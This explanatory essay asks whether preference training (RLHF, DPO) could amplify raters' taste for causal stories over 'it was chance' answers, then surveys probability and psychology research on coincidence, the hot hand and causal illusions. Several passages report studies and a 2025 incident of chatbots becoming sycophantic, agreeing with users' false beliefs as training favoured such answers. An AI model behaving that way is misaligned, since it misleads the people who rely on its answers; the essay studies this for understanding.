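# Does preference training reward AI models for finding causes in random events?

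## How preference training could reward a story over "it was chance"

Preference training is a late stage in making a chatbot, in which developers adjust a language model to give answers that people, or models of people, judge better in comparisons. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write down a rule for "better", but their judgments also contain errors. People readily see causes in chance events. If they also like hearing about causes more than hearing about chance, training on their judgments may teach a model to supply causes that the evidence doesn't support.

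A user might ask a chatbot, "Why has this fund beaten the market five years running?" The chatbot could answer that the manager buys sound companies that other investors have neglected, avoids debt and waits for prices to recover, and that this patience has paid off. That is a causal narrative, an answer that links events into one account through causes, motives or mechanisms. The chatbot could instead give a chance answer, saying that the run was probably mostly luck, because so many funds compete that a few will beat the market five years in a row even if no manager has any skill.

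Which answer is right depends partly on how common skilled managers are. If the manager's results were luck, the story is a case of false coherence, meaning a causal narrative that links events without evidence to support the link. Its individual facts may still be true, for example that the manager buys neglected companies and holds on to them. A rater (anyone who compares or scores model answers) could check each fact and find nothing wrong, because the error is in the claim that the method produced the results.

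### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text from the internet, and train it to imitate about 10,000 good answers so that it responds to questions. The model then writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Most raters are paid annotators who follow detailed instructions, but companies also collect choices from ordinary users, who occasionally see two answers side by side. Each choice only ranks the answers against each other, so the model can learn from it even when both are correct or both are wrong.

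Next comes the reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of picking A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

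The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons. The fund story's score goes up whether they chose it because it was longer, because it was friendlier, or because it named a cause. The reward model has to infer from thousands of other comparisons which feature led to the choice, and it may infer the wrong one.

In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A popular shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the recorded choices. Its objective has the same optimum, so the arithmetic that follows applies to it too.

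### How a 55% preference could become an 88% habit

Suppose raters choose the story about the fund 55% of the time and the chance answer 45% of the time. These figures are hypothetical, since no published study appears to have measured the real ones with matched answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the story would score higher than the chance answer by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. That difference looks small, but its effect depends on how strongly training optimizes for the score.

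A reward model only approximates what people want, and maximizing its scores without limit tends to produce nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the drift. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the new model's answers. A large β keeps the new model close to the starting model.

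With two possible answers the solution is short. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to the other must gain nothing, and that happens when r − β ln(new/old) comes to the same value for both. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

and Lambert derives the same result for any number of answers. For the fund question with β = 0.1, the odds of telling the story go up by a factor of exp(0.20/0.1), about 7.4. A model that told the story half the time before training would tell it about 88% of the time afterwards.

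*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the example's value of 0.1 is realistic and amplifies majorities less than the rest of that range would. The paper also shows that, with two answers, training multiplies each answer's old probability by the share of raters who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β, which is between 10 and 100 for that range. In the paper's own example, the model gives an answer preferred by 80% of raters 99.9999% of the time. A model that started out evenly split would match the raters' shares only at β = 1.

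The table gives the share of answers that tell the story after training, for a model that told it half the time before.

| Raters who choose the story | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that without a penalty, the optimal strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if it scores only slightly higher than the next best.

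Training would amplify a slight preference for chance answers too, making the story disappear just as fast, as the 45% row shows. Amplification can be useful. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in one widely used dataset, and much of that is probably random error, which leaning towards the majority would filter out. Amplification is a problem only if the extra five points for the story come from a bias that raters share.

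The effect also depends on how often the model told the story before training. The same 7.4-fold rise in odds takes a model that told the story 10% of the time to 45%, and one that told it 1% of the time to only 7%. A model that already told it 90% of the time would give the chance answer less than 2% of the time after training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that an answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

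### Where real training departs from the formula

The 88% applies to the optimum, which real training only approximates because reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons and developers stop training before reaching it.

A chatbot can also tell many stories about the fund, of varying quality, and can say "luck" in many ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its mathematics covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Gentle training favours the kind of answer with the higher average score across all pairings, which can differ from the kind that wins most often. Suppose raters choose the story 55% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but in the tenth, where the story is plainly made up, they choose the chance answer 95% of the time. The story's average lead in score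 is then about −0.11, so training would favour the chance answer even though raters slightly prefer the story in most pairings.

When training optimizes harder for reward, the highest-reward answers dominate. The formula weights answers exponentially by reward, so a few stories with very high rewards can outweigh many mediocre ones and reverse the direction of the effect again. A survey of average preferences could therefore miss the effect or predict one that never appears.

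*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two newer sources of reward alongside human feedback. One is automatic checks, mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution. The other is rubrics, written lists of criteria that another model scores one by one. Models also stand in for human raters in plain comparisons. Lambert says that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent, and that nobody outside the leading companies knows the mix they use.

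No program can check why a fund did well, so the reward has to come from a person's or a model's judgment. A rubric could push either way. Points for depth of reasoning would probably help the story, while a point for considering luck would help the chance answer. The method in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses no human preference data, yet people preferred the trained model's creative writing to its base model's 70.5% of the time. Rewards that come from models can evidently still favor what people like, which is the aim in creative writing but might not be for the fund question.

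Developers add these signals together with weights, and the weights can matter as much as the signals. If raters' choices carried a quarter of the total weight and nothing else separated the two answers, the story's lead would shrink from 0.20 to 0.05, and at β = 0.1 the model would give the story 62% of the time instead of 88%. A separate penalty for unsupported claims could cancel or reverse that lead. Changes to training can also weaken a safeguard, as seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

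### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

Three things must be true for raters' preferences to make a chatbot tell more causal stories about chance events. Raters must prefer a causal story even when "it was chance" is the right answer. The reward model must learn that preference and apply it to new questions. Training on the reward model's scores must then make the chatbot tell such stories more often.

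The best evidence about raters would come from pairs of answers that match in length, warmth and confidence and differ only in whether they name a cause. Matching confidence is especially important because answers that cite chance often include a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and raters who mark them down may be penalizing the speaker's uncertainty rather than the chance explanation. Raters should also see similar pairs about events with a known cause, where preferring the causal answer is correct. Psychology experiments on which explanations people find satisfying are indirect evidence because participants were not choosing between chatbot answers. Existing preference data are also indirect because the answers differ in many ways at once.

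A reward model is easier to test than raters, because it only has to score the matched pairs. Its scores may not match the raters' preferences, though. If the stories in its training data were also longer, it may have learned to reward length, and a long chance answer would score just as well. It could also have learned from the many questions that do have a definite cause that good answers name one. It would then score the fund story highly even if raters had no preference on questions of that kind. Training would still produce stories, but because of how the reward model generalises rather than what raters like.

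A chatbot that gives a cause for a lucky streak could have learned the habit before preference training, from the many online articles about the secrets of successful fund managers. To find out whether preference training contributes, researchers need to put the same questions to the same model before and after it. A better experiment would be to train two copies of the model on rewards that differ only in how they treat causal stories.

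Shapira and colleagues have tested much of this chain for sycophancy. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and rarer on the rest. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

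This evidence is indirect for the fund case, and it is mixed, since the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. The two cases may overlap, though, because a question that begins with "why" already implies that there is a reason, and Shapira and colleagues count beliefs that a user implies through the framing of a question. Someone who picks the story over the chance answer may be agreeing with the person who asked rather than showing a preference for stories. Asking "Was it skill or luck?" would help to distinguish these two motives.

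## When "it was largely chance" is the right answer

The question "Was it skill or luck?" has a right answer only if evidence can count for or against luck. Everything that happens has causes of some kind, including events people attribute to chance. A coin lands heads because of how hard someone flicked it and how far it fell, but people call the result chance because nothing about an ordinary toss favours heads over tails.

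An outcome is due to chance in this sense if the kind of cause someone has in mind did not make it more likely. Calling the fund's run luck means that the manager's method did not improve the odds of beating the market. This is a claim about the fund that may be false, but people can check it.

### Chance, ignorance and many small causes

During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German V-1 and V-2 flying bombs were landing in clusters and hitting poorer districts more than others. Griffiths (2004), in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, recounts how R. D. Clarke tested this after the war. Clarke divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and counted how many of the 537 bombs had fallen in each. The numbers of squares with no bombs, one bomb, two bombs and so on fitted what probability theory predicts if every square is equally likely to be hit, so chance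 could explain the clusters.

"The bombs fell at random" is a different statement from "I don't know why they fell there", which describes the speaker's knowledge. If the Germans had secretly been aiming at the docks, a Londoner could still have truthfully said "I don't know", but Clarke's answer that the bombs fell at random would have been wrong.

Unpredictable causes such as wind and small guidance faults probably decided where each bomb landed, but they were unconnected, so they would not explain a cluster. Many small, unconnected causes usually produce the same patterns as chance. Similarly, the fund may have gained from a takeover bid one year and a fall in the currency the next. An answer that credits chance can mention these real causes, but it would be wrong to present them as results of one method.

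Psychologists distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in someone's knowledge of a fact, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) gives an example of each: whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile is an epistemic question, and whether a fair coin will land heads at least once in two flips is an aleatory one. Odds can express either kind. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) recalls that Barack Obama called the raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected home a "55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either in the compound or not, so the odds described what American intelligence knew.

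People tend to say "I'm 90% sure" about facts they might have wrong and "there's a 90% chance" about things they regard as random. Talk of chance often goes with having worked something out. Ülkümen and colleagues collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from two years of the *New York Times*. When a prediction rested on calculation or logic, 94% of the statements used words like "chance" and "likely" rather than "sure" and "confident", compared with 51% when it rested on intuition or gave no basis. Speakers also put a number on 24% of the "chance" statements and 11% of the "sure" statements.

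A chance answer therefore doesn't need a hedge. Someone can say with certainty that a fair coin has a 75% chance of landing heads at least once in two flips. "That was luck, and about thirty managers with no skill will have done the same" is just as firm. A speaker who is unsure whether it was luck can add a hedge, but could add the same hedge to a story about skill. Chance wording may still sound weaker. When Ülkümen and colleagues asked students which phrasing was more natural, the students mostly chose "chance" for events they thought were at most 50% likely and "sure" for those they thought were more likely.

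### Weighing skill against luck

To choose between a cause and chance, one needs to know how plausible each was beforehand and how well each predicts what happened. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probability of the cause with that of chance before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the cause was at work, divided by its probability under chance alone. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which compare the two explanations after the evidence comes in.

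Suppose that 20 of 1,000 fund managers are skilled and beat the market in 70% of years, while the other 980 beat it in half of years. These figures are invented. A skilled manager has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of beating the market five years in a row, and an unskilled one has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance. On average, 3.4 skilled and 30.6 unskilled managers will do so, so a manager with a perfect five-year record has about a 10% chance of being skilled.

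The run is evidence of skill, since it raises the probability that the manager is skilled from 2% to 10%, but luck is still the better answer by a wide margin. Skilled managers are rare, and even they usually fail to win five in a row. An unskilled manager had only a 3% chance of such a run, but that doesn't mean this one is 97% likely to be skilled.

The answer changes with the assumptions. This table gives the probability that a manager with a perfect record is skilled:

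| Skilled managers | After 5 wins in a row | After 10 wins in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 37% |
| 10% | 37% | 76% |
| 20% | 57% | 88% |

If one manager in five were skilled, the causal answer would be the better one after only five years. A chatbot that always attributed winning streaks to luck would then be wrong more often than right.

The same rule applies to the details of a story. The manager may well buy neglected companies and avoid debt, but if unskilled managers do so just as often as skilled ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of skill don't change. If skilled managers were twice as likely to invest that way, the probability of skill would rise from 10% to about 18%.

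Using the rule also requires considering both explanations. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave five language models, including the now outdated GPT-4o, short lists of numbers and asked which other numbers belonged. If the rule behind a list were "even numbers", it would be a suspicious coincidence for the list to contain only powers of two. The models showed little sensitivity to this when asked directly, but more when the prompt listed each number's properties, which made the possible rules explicit. The task did not involve luck, so this is only indirect evidence, but it gives another reason to expect that "Was it skill or luck?" would get better answers than "Why?".

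The fund's record looks puzzling because the user asked about a winner. Among so many managers, at least one was almost certain to win all five years, and users are unlikely to ask about the hundreds who won twice and lost three times. This selection does not change the 10%. A user who picked a manager at random five years earlier and then watched all five wins should reach the same figure.

### How much is "largely"?

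Skill and luck can both contribute to a result, so saying "it was largely chance" is a claim about their shares. Statisticians usually measure the shares by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Over five years, a skilled manager in the example wins 3.5 times on average and an unskilled one 2.5 times. Across all 1,000 managers, that difference in skill adds about 0.02 to the variance in the number of wins and luck adds about 1.25, so luck accounts for roughly 98% of the variance.

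The 98% is luck's share of the differences between managers' records, not its share of any one manager's wins. It also depends on who is in the group. If all 1,000 managers were equally brilliant, luck would account for every difference between their records, even if each of them would easily beat an amateur.

When luck accounts for much of the variation, extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which is called regression to the mean. Of the 34 or so managers with perfect records, about 10% have a 70% chance of winning the next year and the rest have a 50% chance, for an average of 52%. Over the next five years they can expect 2.6 wins each, against 2.5 for managers in general, so nearly all of their lead disappears even though none of them has become worse at the job.

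For measures like exam scores, a person's expected future lead over the average is roughly their present lead times the share of variation that comes from lasting differences. If that share is 70%, a student who scores 20 points above average should expect to score about 14 points above average next time.

Regression to the mean leads people to look for causes. When fund managers are picked out just after their luckiest years, their returns can be expected to drop. If a user asks why a star fund stumbled after five good years, a chatbot could reply that the manager grew complacent or that the fund became too big to invest nimbly. Either might be true, but the drop alone is poor evidence for complacency.

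### Coincidences

The fund's record can be compared with 999 others, but coincidences usually have no comparison group, and people then often judge them by how unlikely they seem. *Are random events perceived as rare?* (2020) reports six experiments in which people mostly called unlikely outcomes more random than likely ones. For instance, they thought a football result was more random when the weaker team won. Only very extreme outcomes, such as a top student failing two exams in a row, made some of them reject chance.

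An event's rarity is a poor guide to whether it happened by chance. As Griffiths points out, eight heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 256, but so does any other particular sequence of eight flips, including ones nobody would remark on. Eight heads stand out because they would be much more likely if something were influencing the coin. Griffiths defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to chance, but not strongly enough to make that alternative believable. He developed the idea further with his supervisor, Joshua Tenenbaum. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* (Johansen and Osman, 2020) gives the example of someone who thinks of an old friend, who then calls. Telepathy would make the call more likely than chance would, but most people consider telepathy so improbable that they still attribute the call to chance.

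Griffiths compares eight coin flips that all land heads in front of a friend who claims psychic powers with eight male rats born in a row after a drug meant to affect their sex. The statistical evidence is identical. The likelihood ratio is 28 in both cases if an influence could make the probability of heads (or males) any value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. Griffiths then showed 101 students results ranging from 47 to 99 heads or males out of 100. Some students decided whether each result was "just a coincidence" or "compelling evidence", and others rated how likely an influence was. Students needed much stronger evidence to believe in psychic powers than in the drug's effect, and reacted to 87 heads about as they did to 63 males.

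Working back from the students' verdicts, Griffiths estimated that the typical student initially gave the psychic power a 0.04% chance of being real and the drug a 23% chance of having an effect. Eight heads raise the first probability to about 1%, and eight males raise the second to about 89%. "That was chance" is therefore right in the first case and probably wrong in the second, and only because of background knowledge. Since the starting probabilities come from the students' own answers, the experiment shows that people weigh evidence against plausibility, but it doesn't show that their sense of what is plausible is correct.

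Judging a striking event also requires considering how many chances it had to occur. When Evelyn Marie Adams won the New Jersey lottery twice, newspapers put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion. *The Power of Coincidence* explains that these are the odds of a given person winning two lotteries with one ticket for each. Millions of people buy tickets, many of them repeatedly, and the statisticians Stephen Samuels and George McCabe found it "practically a sure thing" that someone, somewhere in the United States, would eventually win twice. When a Bulgarian lottery drew the same numbers as the week before, the sports minister ordered an investigation. Scientific American's *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery* makes the same argument about that repeat, noting that many countries hold lottery draws year after year.

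The number of chances for a coincidence can also grow faster than people expect. Among 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any of them could match.

An investigation can still make sense. Lottery fraud is far more plausible than telepathy, and it would become the better explanation if double winners or repeated draws turned up much more often than expected by chance. Clusters can also have causes. During London's 1854 cholera outbreak, the doctor John Snow already suspected a water pump on Broad Street when he found the cases tightly packed around it. The cases clustered on a map of London, as the bombs had, but Snow had a plausible cause that predicted where the cluster would be, and he was right.

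### An overconfident chance answer

Johansen and Osman describe the believer's mistake of inferring a cause that does not exist and the sceptic's opposite mistake of dismissing a real one. Sceptics may have made this mistake about basketball for three decades.

Players, coaches and fans widely believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Each player took 100 shots from a distance where they were expected to make about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and the researchers called belief in the hot hand a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".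 The belief became a textbook example of people seeing patterns in randomness.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that the comparison was biased against finding a hot hand. Their simplest illustration uses three flips of a fair coin. Someone writes down every result that comes immediately after a head, and then works out what share of those results are heads. Of the eight possible sequences, TTT and TTH have no flip after a head. The other six are equally likely:

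| Flips | Results after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average share is 2.5 divided by 6, or 5/12, which is about 42% rather than the 50% almost everyone expects. The coin is still fair, since four of the eight results in the middle column are heads. The average is lower because each sequence counts equally, so the two heads in HHH together count for no more than the single tail in HTT.

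The basketball study averaged over players in the same way. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of going in, will on average have a shooting percentage 8 points lower after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players' percentage was about 4 points higher after three hits, so their gap was 12 points above what steady shooters would be expected to produce. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure separately, the average gap was 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points above the median. Of the 25 players who could be compared, 19 shot better after hits.

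A second method, which avoids the bias, gave similar results. It shuffles each player's hits and misses into every possible order and checks how often the shuffled sequences look as streaky as the real one. The corrected gaps in other shooting studies were also positive, ranging from 4 points in one experiment to about 18 in a close replication of the Cornell study.

Some streaks are still due to chance, since a steady 50% shooter will sometimes make five shots in a row. Miller and Sanjurjo think players and coaches probably see a hot hand at times when there is none. Players and coaches may also overrate its effect when it is real. But a chatbot that told a fan in 2010 that the hot hand was a proven illusion would have been wrong, even though it was repeating the expert consensus.

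The original study had found no clear gap and concluded that fans were imagining one. Even without the bias, that was a large step, because several of its tests were too weak to detect a hot hand of realistic size. A flat "it was chance" is much safer for a lottery draw, where people know how the machine picks the numbers. Nobody had that kind of knowledge about basketball players, and the 1985 figures could have supported at most "we looked for an effect and didn't find one".

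## Why people see patterns and causes in random events

Researchers can test whether people see patterns that aren't there by using coin tosses or invented medical records, because they know there is no cause to find. People often find one anyway, although the size of the error depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. Basketball is a poor test because nobody knows how a player's chances really change from shot to shot.

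### A pattern, a cause or a story

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word "apophenia" in 1958 for an early stage of schizophrenia in which patients see connections everywhere that feel specially meaningful to them. Psychologists now use it more broadly for seeing meaningful patterns in unrelated or random things, which healthy people do all the time. In experiments, they usually call it illusory pattern perception. For example, an investor might see a shape in the random movements of a fund's price and take it as a sign that the price will rise.

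A causal illusion is the belief that one thing causes another when it doesn't. For example, an investor might believe that a fund has good years because it avoids debt, when funds that borrow have just as many. The narrative fallacy is turning a sequence of facts into a causal story and then trusting the story too much. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb introduced the term in *The Black Swan* (2007).

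These errors can occur separately. Someone can see a face in a cloud without thinking that anything put it there, or believe that a pill cured a headache without a longer story about it. But experimenters don't always distinguish between these errors, and some count superstitions and conspiracy theories as patterns.

People see patterns partly because chance produces more clusters than they expect. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the probability of getting at least four heads or four tails in a row is about 46%. People who try to imitate a coin tend to avoid such runs. *Two simple cognitive tendencies emerge as surprisingly powerful predictors of belief in pseudoscience* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Javier Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues asked 108 psychology students in Barcelona to repeatedly choose heads or tails at random. The students repeated their last choice less often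 than a coin would have. Anyone who expects a coin to alternate that often will find an ordinary run of four suspicious.

### The contingency experiment

Psychologists usually study causal illusions with a task described in *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015). A participant plays a doctor and sees the records of invented patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and then whether they recovered. After 40 or 50 patients, the participant rates how well the drug works, typically from 0 (not at all) to 100 (perfectly).

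The rating can be compared with a simple measure of how much difference the drug made:

ΔP = P(recovery given the drug) − P(recovery without the drug)

A positive ΔP suggests that the drug helps patients recover, and a negative one suggests that it hinders recovery. If ΔP is zero, patients recovered just as often without the drug, so the records provide no evidence that it has any effect.

Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, used 48 patients with headaches:

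| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 18 | 6 |
| Did not take it | 18 | 6 |

In both groups 18 of 24 patients recovered, so ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Participants nevertheless gave the drug an average rating of about 50 out of 100.

The illusion is stronger when the outcome is common. Matute and colleagues report that people consistently see a stronger causal link between a drug and recovery when 75% of patients recover than when 25% do, even though the drug is useless in both cases. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019) describes a classic experiment in which Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked people how much control they had over a green light by pressing a button. The button did nothing, but people thought they had more control when the light came on often. *Causal illusions in children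 when the outcome is frequent* (Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute, 2017) gives the example of a football fan with a lucky armchair. The fan is likewise more likely to credit the armchair if the team usually wins.

The illusion also gets stronger when the supposed cause is common. If 48 patients see a useless drug make no difference, the number who take it and recover is 48 multiplied by the share who take it and the share who recover:

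| Patients who take the drug | Take it and recover, if 75% of all patients recover | Take it and recover, if 25% do |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 27 | 9 |
| 50% | 18 | 6 |
| 25% | 9 | 3 |

ΔP is zero in all six cases, but someone who mainly notices patients who took the drug and got better will see 27 apparent successes in one case and 3 in another. People seem to give those patients extra weight. When Barreiro and colleagues asked how important each recovery rate was for judging the drug, participants rated the treated patients' rate a few points higher on average than the untreated patients' rate. Those who favoured the treated patients' rate most also tended to think the drug worked best.

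When a possible cause is usually present, people also have few cases without it to compare. An investor who has only seen the fund's manager buy neglected companies can't tell how the manager would have done with another method. People's own choices can create the same problem. In versions of the task where participants decide who gets the drug, those who give it most often tend to have the strongest illusion that it works.

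### Are these ratings really illusions?

Peter Lovibond and colleagues object that participants may be reasoning sensibly from assumptions that the experimenter doesn't share. The records don't show why some patients took the drug. A participant might suppose that doctors gave it to the sickest patients, in which case equal recovery rates would suggest that the drug worked.

Barreiro and colleagues tested this by telling half of their 260 participants that a coin toss decided who got the drug, and showing them the toss for each patient. This made no difference to the ratings, which averaged 55 for those who saw the coin and 53 for the rest. In a second experiment, the researchers also explained that random assignment spreads other causes of recovery evenly between the groups, and excluded 26 people who failed a question about it. The averages were 50 and 48. Most participants said that untreated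 patients had recovered naturally, yet only 24% in the first experiment credited natural recovery alone for the treated patients. Another 58% credited both the drug and natural recovery, and 16% credited only the drug. Some participants may have thought that a strong immune system helps the drug to work, which random assignment wouldn't rule out.

The rating scale is a bigger problem. On a scale from 0 to 100 the right answer is 0, so any mistake or doubt raises the average. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, replaced the drug with a light on a strange machine that gave electric shocks. This story gave participants no reason in advance to think the light did anything. Shocks followed 75% of the time whether the light was on or off. Participants who used the usual scale gave an average rating of 57. Those who used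 a scale from −100 (the light prevents shocks) to 100 (it causes them) gave an average of 39.

So the usual scale exaggerates the illusion by nearly half but doesn't create it. If people had merely been unsure, their answers on the two-way scale should have been spread evenly around zero. They also expected far too few shocks with the light off. They estimated 45 in 100 observations, compared with about 72 with the light on, which was nearly right. The light had been off in only 8 of the 32 trials, so they had little evidence for the lower estimate. In a second experiment, the light was on half the time and shocks came half the time. People learned both rates accurately but still thought that the light caused shocks, which they could have ruled out only by comparing the rates.

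### Treating luck as a sign of skill

In the contingency experiment, participants have to work out from the records that the drug is useless. With a coin toss, people know from the start that the outcome is random. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 12,000 participants in total. Most of the experiments asked people to predict five tosses of a fair coin. Some used a virtual coin, and in others participants tossed a real quarter themselves. Chance alone decided who did well, and about 1 person in 32 got all five right.

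The researchers then asked how many of another 20 tosses each person expected to predict correctly. Everyone should have said 10, but each additional correct guess in the earlier tosses raised the expected number by 0.7 to 1.2, depending on the experiment. Lucky people usually expected only slightly more than 10, while unlucky people expected well below 10. People who had guessed well also placed slightly riskier bets on their next predictions, and in most of the experiments they gave more credit to skill.

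Knowing about probability helped only a little. Participants who answered all four questions on a short probability test still raised their expectations by 0.5 to 0.6 for each correct guess. The effect was stronger among people who had switched between heads and tails than among those who called heads every time, perhaps because people who switched could credit their choices for the results.

In one experiment, Roberts and colleagues also asked participants to write advice on how to predict coin tosses. The more tosses participants had guessed correctly, the more confident they were that their advice would help another person. Something similar happens with the fund when people treat a run of luck as a method that others can learn. The fund manager is far more likely to have a method than someone guessing coin tosses, though, and a five-year record is some evidence of skill, as the 10% calculation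 showed. The coin experiment shows that people shift their expectations even when the evidence should count for practically nothing.

Thinking about one's own ability can't be the whole explanation. Some participants made no predictions and just watched a virtual coin, earning money for heads. For every extra head they saw in five tosses, they expected almost one more in the next 20. They seem to have treated the five tosses as information about the coin, although they had been told it was fair.

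### From causes to stories

A list of separate causes is harder to remember than a story that connects them. *Reducing the causal illusion* (2025) describes causal thinking as what lets people build coherent narratives, and suggests that people overuse it because it is so useful. Taleb argues that facts take effort to store and that a story compresses them. His example, from the novelist E. M. Forster, contrasts a king and queen who both died with a queen who died of grief after the king did. The second version contains more information but is easier to remember. Taleb worries that compression also removes the randomness, so the past looks more orderly than it was.

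One of his examples comes from the day in December 2003 when American forces announced the capture of Saddam Hussein. Bloomberg reported that US government bonds had risen because the capture might not reduce terrorism. Half an hour later bond prices had fallen, and Bloomberg said this was because the capture made risky investments more attractive. Each headline sounds reasonable alone. But if the capture could explain a rise and a fall equally well, it was no reason to expect one over the other, and the likelihood ratio was 1.

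The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that people's confidence in a story depends on how well its parts fit together and hardly at all on how much evidence they have. Knowing little can even make a story more convincing, because there are fewer facts to fit into it. In his example, a detailed history of the good decisions made by Google's founders makes their success look inevitable, but a year after starting the company they were willing to sell it for less than a million dollars, and the prospective buyer thought the price was too high. Kahneman tests such a story by asking whether it would have allowed someone to predict the outcome.

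He applied a similar test to investment. A firm gave him the yearly results of about 25 advisers over eight years, and he compared their rankings in every pair of years. The average correlation was 0.01, so an adviser's rank in one year barely helped predict their rank in the next. The firm had been paying bonuses for these results as if they reflected skill.

Taleb and Kahneman make a persuasive case with examples, but neither measured how often people trust stories too much, and some stories about successful firms are correct. An experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1983 gives the argument firmer support. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people in that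 time. The typical estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

This can't be right, because every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

since the cases in which both happen are only some of the cases in which A happens. Judging the combination to be more likely is the conjunction fallacy. Adding an earthquake gave people a cause that made the flood easy to picture, even though each added detail is another thing that has to be true. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, a murder seemed more likely once the description included a motive.

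The same rule applies to the fund. "The manager beat the market by buying neglected companies and avoiding debt" can't be more probable than "the manager beat the market". But a detailed explanation isn't necessarily less probable than "it was luck", because luck and skill are competing explanations and neither includes the other. The conjunction fallacy shows how extra causes can make a story more believable, but it doesn't follow that people should always prefer the shorter answer.

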